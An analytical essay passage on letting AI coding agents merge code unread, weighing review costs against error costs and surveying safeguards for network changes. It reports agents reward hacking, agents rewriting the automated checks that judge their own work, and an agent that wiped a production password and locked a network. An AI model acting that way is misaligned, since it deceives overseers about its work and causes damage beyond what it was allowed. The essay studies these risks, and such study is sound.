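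Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent earned its score without doing what the user wanted. That seems too broad, because an honest programmer can also build features that work separately but fail when combined. For a team deciding whether to merge unread code, the cause of a failure matters less than the fact that the visible tests missed it.

In this experiment, Zhao and colleagues never let the hidden results influence the code, whereas StrongDM's *The Principles* describes a loop that "runs until the holdout scenarios pass". Even if the agent never sees a scenario, it keeps changing the code until the scenario passes, so the scenarios gradually become another target. The team could avoid this by keeping some scenarios out of the loop and using them only to decide whether to release.

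### Three premises and three changes

Lopopolo's claim that mistakes are easy to correct justifies merging unread code only if people or monitoring find errors soon after the merge, the errors are easy to undo, and automated checks cover what matters.

A change to a page's layout usually meets all three. If an agent pushes a button off the edge of the screen, the next person to open the page will probably notice, and reverting the change puts it back. Software can compare screenshots from before and after the change. But a checkout button that disappears only on an old phone nobody at the company uses could cost sales for weeks.

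Suppose an agent writes a clean-up job that deletes accounts nobody has used for a year, but it fails to count logins made through Okta. Tests would miss the error if their sample data contained no accounts that use Okta. Customers will complain within hours, so the company finds the error quickly. Reverting the code stops further deletions but does not bring the accounts back. The company has to restore them from a backup, and may lose anything customers did after it was made. The premise that mistakes are easy to correct fails here, as it does for a network change that cuts off the connection needed to undo it. The company could make this mistake easier to correct by having the job only mark accounts as deleted and erase them 30 days later.

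A security flaw may have no symptoms. Suppose a page for downloading invoices checks that the customer has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them. Ordinary customers get the right invoices, so nobody finds the flaw until someone, possibly a thief, tries another customer's invoice number. The repair is one line of code, but the company can't take back the invoices that have leaked. An automated check would catch the flaw only if somebody had thought to write a scenario in which one customer asks for another's invoice. StrongDM's scenarios most need to cover this sort of fault because its product manages permissions.

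### When waiting costs more than mistakes

The trade can be written as an inequality. Merging a change unread pays when

D > Δp × C

D is the cost saved by not waiting for a reader, including the reader's time. Δp is the added chance of merging an error because nobody read the change, and C is what such an error costs. C can be broken down further:

C = (time until found × harm per hour) + cost of repair

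Finding errors quickly keeps the first part of C small, and easy reverts keep the second part small. Good automated checks keep Δp small because they leave fewer errors for a reader to catch. Δp also depends on the reader, since a reviewer who would have missed the invoice flaw doesn't reduce the chance of it getting through.

In an invented example, skipping review saves $60 per change. Reviewing a layout change to an internal dashboard lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2%, and a fault costs $500. A change to the customer database has the same chance of an ordinary fault, but if unreviewed it also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of destroying records, which would cost $2 million. Review lowers that chance to 1 in 20,000.

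| | Dashboard layout | Customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not waiting | $60 | $60 |
| Added cost of ordinary faults | 3% × $500 = $15 | 3% × $500 = $15 |
| Added cost of lost records | None | 0.015% × $2 million = $300 |
| Average result of merging unread | Gain of $45 | Loss of $255 |

The team could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the database from its own experience. If it merges 1,000 such changes unread, there is an 82% chance that none of them destroys any records. The team would then seem to have saved $45,000 and would see no reason to stop. But merging a change unread saves money on average only if it adds less than about a 1 in 44,000 chance of losing records. To show from experience alone that unread changes are that safe, the team would need to merge roughly 133,000 of them without a loss. Even if none of OpenAI's 1,500 pull requests caused a disaster, they would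 show only that the chance was probably below 1 in 500.

Lopopolo is right that waiting does more harm when throughput is high, as the queueing model predicts, but errors can do more harm too. According to the interview, the team was producing five to ten pull requests per engineer per day by January 2026. With seven engineers, that is 35 to 70 merges a day. If a fault takes a day to find, agents may already have built on it in several of those changes, and someone will have to disentangle them before reverting it.

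### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The size of Δp depends on how much a person would add to the automated checks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* ("lights-off" means running with little or no human supervision). They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source repositories and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before merging, and people had found the other half only afterwards. AI reviewers then examined the original pull requests without being told that there was a bug. A bug counted as caught if it appeared among a reviewer's top five findings.

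The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those found later. Overall it caught 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model released about five months earlier.

Unlike Anthropic's own figures, these results make it possible to compare the AI reviewer with human reviewers. Suppose human reviewers catch a share *h* of all the bugs that anybody eventually finds. The AI reviewer would catch 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*) of the total, where the first term is for bugs the humans caught and the second is for bugs they missed. This is more than *h* as long as *h* is below about 76%. If human reviewers are as poor at finding bugs as the earlier studies at Microsoft suggest, replacing them with this AI reviewer would catch more bugs, at least in projects like these.

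AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs could be understood only with knowledge of the wider project. These tasks are also a more reliable test, since the models can't have seen the code in training. The reviewers did worse on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code, and on problems other than incorrect behaviour. The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found, which could include security flaws with no symptoms. Yang and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved, and recommend more review effort for more complex changes.

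Agents can also change the checks themselves. In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) set up a group of agents that ran on a schedule and coordinated through GitHub. Daily merges rose 15-fold as they introduced the agents, but at least 5.6% of the issues marked as fixed had incorrect fixes. The agents filed 95% of new issues and wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the automated checks. A rising count of solved issues is little evidence of progress when agents supply the issues, the solutions and much of the checking. StrongDM's practice of storing scenarios elsewhere offers some protection against agents changing the checks. OpenAI's agents wrote the product's tests and the configuration that ran them, so the team depended more on its smoke test and on reading code after the merge.

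### HumanLayer turned review back on

The clearest published reversal comes from another company, HumanLayer. In *Why Software Factories Fail*, its chief executive, Horthy (2026), says the company stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Eventually it had a fault that the agents could not fix, however the engineers prompted them. Someone had to investigate code that nobody had read for months while customers waited for the service to come back. HumanLayer has since restored human review.

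Horthy blames the way companies train coding models, which rewards a patch that passes its tests and does not penalise one that makes the next change harder. The problems caused by a bad design may appear only months later, when they are difficult to trace to one decision. He admits he can't prove this with existing benchmarks. HumanLayer's experiment also began with much weaker agents than today's. Horthy also cites the analytics company Faros AI, whose data on 22,000 developers link heavy AI use with 242.7% more incidents per pull request and 57.9% more incidents per month. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because if they described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros AI says output rose.

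His experience does show that the inequality above leaves out one drawback, the team's loss of familiarity with its own code. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he often lost track of the state of the code, and once failed to notice that a colleague had replaced the tool his agents used to control the app. The team holds a daily 45-minute meeting to share what has changed. At five to ten pull requests per engineer per day, that comes to 4.5 to 9 minutes of engineer time per pull request, about as long as a quick review, though most teams would hold a daily meeting anyway.

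OpenAI's team nevertheless continued to speed up. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reported in June that the team had reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week. Tessl says the team started at 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own account says 3.5 a day, so the increase was probably about fourfold, not twentyfold. Without a count of faults, neither figure shows whether mistakes stayed easy to fix.

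StrongDM's experiment is harder to track. Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM a month after McCarthy's post (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). McCarthy now runs Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings", according to his profile on Sched, an events site. Neither the sale nor his departure shows whether the factory produced reliable software.

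PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, a reply to Horthy, says few companies have publicly gone as far as StrongDM. At PostHog, which makes product analytics software, agents write about 70% of pull requests and people at least skim 80% or more of those. PostHog thinks full automation may become reasonable once agents can see how customers use the product, because that would help them make better design decisions.

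Horthy would instead have people make some of the decisions before the code is written. They would agree on the product's behaviour, then on how its parts fit together and how the program should be designed, so that reviewing the finished code takes less time. A plan is shorter than the code it leads to, but people can just as easily approve it without reading it, and Lopopolo warns in his talk that this can lock an agent into bad instructions. He recommends either reviewing the plan carefully as a separate document or skipping it and giving the agent a well-specified task.

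## Network changes: when a mistake can block its own repair

Lopopolo's argument for merging code without reading it depends on mistakes being easy to correct. Mistakes in network changes can be hard to correct, because engineers usually reach a firewall or router over the same network that it controls. If a bad change cuts that connection, the command to undo it can't get through.

### From a source of truth to the devices

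Organisations that treat network settings like code often start from a source of truth, a structured record of what the network should contain, such as its servers, their addresses and the connections allowed between them. Software combines this record with templates to generate each device's settings in its manufacturer's syntax. A pull request changes the record, and deployment loads the newly generated settings onto the devices.

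In the earlier firewall example, suppose the reporting server has the address 10.20.5.17. The correct rule would let only that address, written as 10.20.5.17/32, reach the customer database. The agent instead wrote 10.20.0.0/16, which covers all 65,536 addresses beginning with 10.20, including those of every computer in the office.

Even before AI, writing the rule was not the slow part of a network change. *Automating the long pole of network changes*, from the makers of the network-checking tool Batfish, argues that with older kinds of automation, a company saves only tens of minutes on each request if software generates and deploys the change but people still check it by hand.

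### Why reading the change is not enough

A careful engineer might spot the /16, but many network faults are harder to see because the effect of a line depends on settings elsewhere. Most firewalls apply the first rule that matches, so a new line may do nothing if an earlier one already blocks the traffic, or it may override a later one that protected the database. The office's access to the database also depends on every other firewall and router along the way.

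*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used 231 deliberately broken configurations based on real network layouts, with up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines. The faults touched less than 1% of the lines on average but broke up to half of each network's intended behaviours, such as a certain router being able to reach a certain block of addresses. The researchers planted the faults, so the results don't show how often small edits do so much damage, but they do suggest that risk routing based on the size of a change would work badly for networks.

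A mistake at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows that a dangerous edit can look harmless. Networks use a system called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can deliver traffic to. On 22 January 2026, Cloudflare wanted its Miami router to stop announcing some addresses that belonged to its Bogotá data centre. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reproduces the change, which only deletes lines naming the list of Bogotá addresses.

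Under the old policy, the router announced a route if it was internal and on the Bogotá list. Deleting the list left only the first condition, so the router announced every IPv6 route that Cloudflare shares internally, including routes it had learned from other companies. Traffic for those companies then flowed into Miami, where Cloudflare's filters discarded up to 12 gigabits per second. A reviewer who saw nine deletions would naturally expect the router to announce fewer routes.

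Cloudflare merged a change to its automation code at 19:52, and the automation ran on the Miami router at 20:25. A post-merge reviewer would have had 33 minutes to find the fault. An engineer undid the damage by hand at 20:50 and paused the automation so it wouldn't apply the bad policy again. Cloudflare called the error automated in its report but did not mention AI.

### Red Hat's two approvals

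Red Hat, which sells the automation software Ansible, published a workflow in September 2026 that uses AI for firewall changes but keeps people in charge. It begins when someone files a request in ServiceNow, which tracks requests and approvals. In Red Hat's example, the request is for an application server that needs to reach a database.

Ansible first compares the live firewalls with the main version of the configuration in GitHub and stops if they differ. A language model then traces the path between the two machines, works out which firewalls are in the way and proposes rules as structured data. Ansible turns these into a pull request with the model's reasons attached. Once an engineer approves it, Ansible opens a change request, and the model drafts a summary of the risk, the impact and the rollback plan. A change advisory board must also approve the change request before Ansible loads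 the rules and checks them. Ansible rolls the change back if the deployment fails and merges the pull request if it succeeds.

The model never connects to a firewall or sees a password, so it can't do what Amazon's Kiro did in December. The workflow also stops if the requested port has no matching application defined on the firewall, and an engineer has to define one. The pull request shows the proposed rule in a short table, where a reviewer would have a fair chance of noticing 10.20.0.0/16. But the model writes the explanations that accompany both approvals. If its interpretation of the request is wrong, the engineer and the board would probably both read a plausible explanation of the wrong rule.

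Red Hat demonstrated the workflow in a lab with two virtual firewalls, one router and two small machines. It gives no figures from a working network, and a large increase in requests would strain several parts of the design. Suppose, hypothetically, that the board meets for an hour each week and spends five minutes on each change, so it can decide 12. If agents help staff file 40 requests a week, the board must either spend only 90 seconds on each or leave 28 waiting.

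Waiting is also risky, because the model's analysis describes the firewalls as they were when the request came in. Red Hat's list of steps includes a comparison with the live firewalls before the analysis, but not another before deployment. If 30 other changes go in during the wait, a rule that was safe when the engineer approved it may no longer be safe. Requests could also block each other. Until a newly loaded rule is merged, the live firewalls differ from the main version, so any new request would fail the comparison and stop.

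In many companies, merging triggers deployment, so auto-merge can put an unread rule straight onto the firewall. In Red Hat's workflow, merging comes last and only records what has already happened. Auto-merge there would add the rule to the main version after the engineer approved it but before the board did. The next request would then stop because the main version didn't match the firewall.

Automatic approval would be the riskier shortcut. If GitHub accepted Copilot's approval and the automation didn't check who had given it, the first human approval would no longer be needed. The second wouldn't be needed either if the company approved routine firewall changes in advance. The rule could then reach the firewall without anyone reading it, and a company that handles card payments might also break the compliance rules on approving changes.

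### Are agents already changing networks unread?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent merging or applying a harmful network change that nobody had read. The closest is an anecdote from the programmer Steve Yegge, quoted in Willison (2025). Yegge gave an agent access to his live systems on Google Cloud, and it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". He doesn't explain what the agent locked or how he got back in. Amazon's outage of 5 March followed a change that bypassed approval, but the published accounts don't link the change to an AI tool.

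This silence is weak evidence of safety, because agents seem to be working on live networks already. In a survey of 1,000 IT and network leaders by Cisco and the research firm Omdia, 51% said they use AI agents in production to take corrective action in real time (Desmond, 2026, *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role*). Of those surveyed, 56% were comfortable giving AI a large or fully autonomous role only if a person approves its actions, and 24% were comfortable with no human oversight.

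Cisco sells networking equipment and AI tools to run it, so it benefits if customers believe their competitors have already made this move. Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026) also describes the 51% more loosely, as organisations that have "deployed agentic AI in production", which could include agents that only give advice. Organisations may also be comfortable with unsupervised changes without allowing them. Still, if even a tenth of these organisations let agents act alone, the agents have probably made some harmful changes. Companies may have fixed them quietly or, as Amazon did in December, attributed them to the person who set the permissions.

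*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) surveys AI systems for running networks and computer services, including one in use at Meta. It concludes that the published work on several of them does not by itself provide independent assurance that it is safe to give them authority over live systems.

### Facebook and Cloudflare: how fast and how far

Outages that began with people or ordinary automation provide better evidence of what one network change can do. In October 2021, Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down every connection in it. A bug in the software meant to stop dangerous commands let this one through.

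A safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses. These servers are designed to treat lost contact with the data centres as a fault at their own site and stop announcing themselves to the internet. This works well when one site fails, but this time every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers stopped announcing themselves, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers even though they were still running.

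Engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for emergencies. The loss of DNS had also broken many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where locks and hardened equipment slowed them down. They then restored services gradually, because a sudden return of traffic could have overloaded the electrical systems.

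Facebook's report does not mention AI, and the outage happened before coding agents were in use. The company has not said why the emergency network was also down. When Communications of the ACM asked about the software that should have stopped the command, Facebook had nothing to add to its report.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions that made one query return duplicate rows (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot detector, and the file grew from about 60 entries to more than the 200 that the software could load. When Cloudflare sent the file to every machine on its network, the software that handles customers' traffic began to fail. The first errors came 23 minutes after the permissions change, and most traffic did not recover for about three hours.

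Cloudflare had introduced the permissions change gradually, but this didn't contain the damage, because even one updated part of the database could produce a bad file for the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare built a new file every five minutes, sometimes from an updated part and sometimes not, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack.

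On 5 December, while protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, Cloudflare made a change through its gradual deployment system, then found that an internal testing tool didn't work with it (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers turned the tool off with a second change, using a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, but by then the change had reached every server.

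AI played only an incidental part in these two outages. The November file fed a machine-learning model that detects bots, but Prince does not suggest that AI wrote or applied the permissions change. Cloudflare's December report does not mention AI.

More careful reading would probably not have prevented either one. One change gave database users a clearer view of tables they could already use, and the other turned off a testing tool that customers never touch. Both seem like changes that Vercel or Meta would want to rate as low-risk.

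Both outages also made their own repair harder. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's security systems kept staff from some of the tools they needed, and that some internal systems depended on others that were down. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed.

### Gates that do not depend on reading speed

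Several kinds of gate can check or limit each network change, no matter how many arrive. The table compares how these gates would handle the faulty database rule and a rule that mistakenly blocks the engineers' own access to the firewall.

| Gate | Rule that opens the database to the office | Rule that locks out the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Computed reachability | Caught if someone compares access before and after | Caught if the model includes the engineers' connection |
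| Emulated copy | Missed unless a test tries another office computer | Caught if the copy includes that connection |
| Standing rules | Caught if a rule limits who may reach the database | Caught if a rule protects engineers' access |
| Staged rollout | Missed, but fewer sites are exposed at first | Caught at the first site |
| Emergency access | No help in finding it | Engineers can get in and undo it |
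| Cap on concurrent changes | Missed, but easier to trace later | Fewer firewalls affected |
| Confirmed commit | Missed if software only tests that it can still connect | Undone automatically |

Most of these gates work well for a lockout because it is obvious as soon as it happens. The database rule is harder to catch because nothing stops working.

### Computing what a change would do

Batfish reads the configuration files of a whole network and calculates which traffic each device would pass. It can do this before a change is deployed, without sending any traffic. Its recommended tests check that the change has its intended effect, violates no standing policy, and alters nothing else.

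In one Batfish example, a change opens two ports on a firewall so that outsiders can reach a new service. The change is correct, but Batfish finds that routers elsewhere would still block traffic to one of the ports, a problem that a person reading the firewall change would have had no reason to notice.

The faulty database rule passes the first test because the reporting server can now reach the database. The comparison in the third test shows the fault, which is that the rest of the office can reach it too. A reviewer can understand that result in seconds, or software can reject any change that gives access to a machine not named in the request. But if the engineer's request didn't limit access to one server, a check based on that request would accept the rule.

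The calculation depends on an accurate model of the network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that a gate guarantees only the properties it checks, and only in the model it uses. It offers no protection against outdated information, conditions missing from the model, or bugs in the gate itself, like the one at Facebook. Asadli and colleagues add that this kind of analysis can't diagnose temporary faults or poor performance.

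They also tested whether Batfish helps agents to repair networks. When GPT-5 mini could check its work with Batfish as it worked, new breakages fell from 4.4% to 1.3% of all behaviours that were broken either before or after the repair. The model's repair rate also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%, perhaps because the feedback made it more cautious. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and today's best models would surely repair more. Batfish also marked the final results, so the experiment can't show how many faults lay outside Batfish's model.

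### Testing on a copy

An emulated network runs manufacturers' own router software on virtual machines, so it can reproduce quirks that a calculation might leave out and let an agent make mistakes without harming anyone. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave agents 480 tasks on such networks and scored the results with hidden tests. The best agent, based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed every test on 85.2% of the tasks. Its average score was 96.1%, so most of its failures were probably near misses, which can still cause an outage on a live network. The study did not include the strongest models from American companies.

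Passing every test would not prove a change safe either. Liu and colleagues checked for unwanted effects only where the instructions explicitly prohibited them, and warn that a configuration could pass while leaking routes or breaking connections outside the task. The faulty database rule would pass for the same reason. A test from the reporting server would succeed, and the problem would appear only in a test from another office computer, which should fail but would succeed.

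*Aether* (2026) describes agents that could help with this by reading the purpose of a change, planning suitable checks, and running them with several tools and a digital twin, a working model of the live network. An agent that understood why the reporting server needed access might also try another computer.

A lab copy of a network can also differ from the real one. Cisco reports that a routine change at Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, passed all its standard lab tests and still disrupted the live network. Cisco has a reason to stress the weaknesses of ordinary labs, since it has been developing its own validation tool with Swisscom. But the problem is familiar, because a lab rarely has as many devices or as much traffic as the real network.

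### Rules that no change may break

A company can write down rules that must always hold, so that nobody has to think of the right test for each change. For example, a rule might allow only the reporting server and the database administrators' computers to reach the customer database. Batfish can check every proposed change against this rule, and the faulty line fails the check no matter who wrote it or what the request said. The line would pass a looser rule that only blocked access from the internet.

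Some standing rules can also run on the devices. After the January leak, Cloudflare began adding safeguards to its routers that stop them from passing on routes learned from certain other networks, even if a faulty policy would allow it. The equivalent for the database would be a blocking rule near the top of the firewall's list, in a part of the configuration that agents can't edit.

These rules cover only the problems somebody thought to write a rule for, often after an incident. Even after an incident, a similar one may still happen. Herdes and Strickx say the January leak was very similar to an outage Cloudflare had in 2020.

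### Widening a change slowly

Before its two big outages, Cloudflare released software in stages but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. New software went to employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and rolled back automatically if something went wrong. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended this staged process to most of its internal configuration changes. The company says this would have caught the November fault while it affected only a small percentage of traffic. The claim is plausible because the fault produced a burst of errors that software could easily detect.

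The faulty database rule produces no errors. Each office that receives it works as before, so an automatic rollout would carry on to the next. The company could instead watch for computers connecting to the database for the first time, but that would warn it only after somebody had used the opening. A staged rollout still leaves time for other checks, if someone makes them before it finishes.

Releasing a change in stages is also less reliable at containing network faults than software faults. The January policy ran on a single router, the smallest possible stage, and still drew in other companies' traffic.

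### A way in that does not use the network

Emergency access determines how long a lockout lasts, though it doesn't catch the mistakes that cause one. It must not depend on whatever has failed, and Facebook's experience suggests that a company may not discover a hidden dependency until it needs that access. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

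Wider emergency access also gives attackers more ways in. Facebook decided that strong everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. A company that relies more on agents could reasonably deny them access to the emergency route, so that a faulty automated change can't block both the normal route and the emergency one.

### Limiting how much changes at once

Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 is the best argument for limiting the pace of changes. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses for Cloudflare to announce. Staff used to remove these by hand when a customer asked, and Cloudflare wrote a clean-up task to automate this. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but because of a bug it received a list of all the blocks and began deleting them.

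The code had gone through review and testing and spent 15 days in the main version before Cloudflare deployed it. The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Restoring the last of them took more than four additional hours, partly because the task had also deleted records of how customers used the blocks. The report does not mention AI.

A hypothetical limit of 20 removals an hour without a person's approval would have stopped Cloudflare's task within its first minute. The company plans a similar safeguard, a circuit breaker that halts deployment when changes happen too fast or too broadly. Such a limit can work even if reviewers miss the bug, but it wouldn't stop the faulty database rule, which is a single change.

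Another kind of cap limits how many changes are in progress at once. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a 2025 AWS outage in which two automated systems were each working correctly. One was slow to apply an old configuration, while the other applied a newer one and started deleting old ones. The slow system overwrote the new configuration with the old one just as the clean-up deleted the old one. The fault came from the timing, so testing either system alone would not have revealed it.

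A company could avoid many such collisions by allowing only one change at a time on each firewall and watching it for ten minutes before starting the next. That would also make it easier to tell which change caused a problem. But changes would have to wait in a queue, and each firewall could take at most 48 in an eight-hour day. There is little published evidence on what the limit should be.

### Undoing a change unless someone confirms it

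Confirmed commit makes a change temporary until someone confirms it. On Juniper's routers, for example, an engineer can apply new settings with a time limit, ten minutes by default. If no one confirms them in time, the router restores the old settings. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, includes the same feature as an option.

If a rule locks the engineers out, they can't send the confirmation, and the firewall undoes the change ten minutes later, restoring their access. The timer runs on the device, so it works even when the network is down. Unlike Meta's waiting period, which ends with a bot's change being merged if nobody objects, this timer removes a change if nobody confirms it, so an overloaded team gets fewer changes rather than unread ones.

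The feature restores only the settings on that device, so it could not have brought back the records that Cloudflare's clean-up task deleted. It is also unclear whether it would have helped Facebook, which hasn't disclosed what its command did. If a change involves 40 firewalls and the confirmation reaches only 30, the other ten go back to their old settings, leaving the network with a mix of old and new settings that nobody tested.

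The timer provides no protection if deployment software sends the confirmation as soon as it has loaded the settings. The software should open a new connection before confirming, because many firewalls let existing connections continue after a rule changes, even if the new rule would block new ones.

That check would still confirm the faulty database rule, because the rule doesn't affect the engineers' connection. To catch the fault, the software would also have to try a connection that should be blocked, such as one from an ordinary office computer to the database. If that connection succeeded, the software could withhold its confirmation, and the firewall would remove the rule within ten minutes, even if no one had read it.
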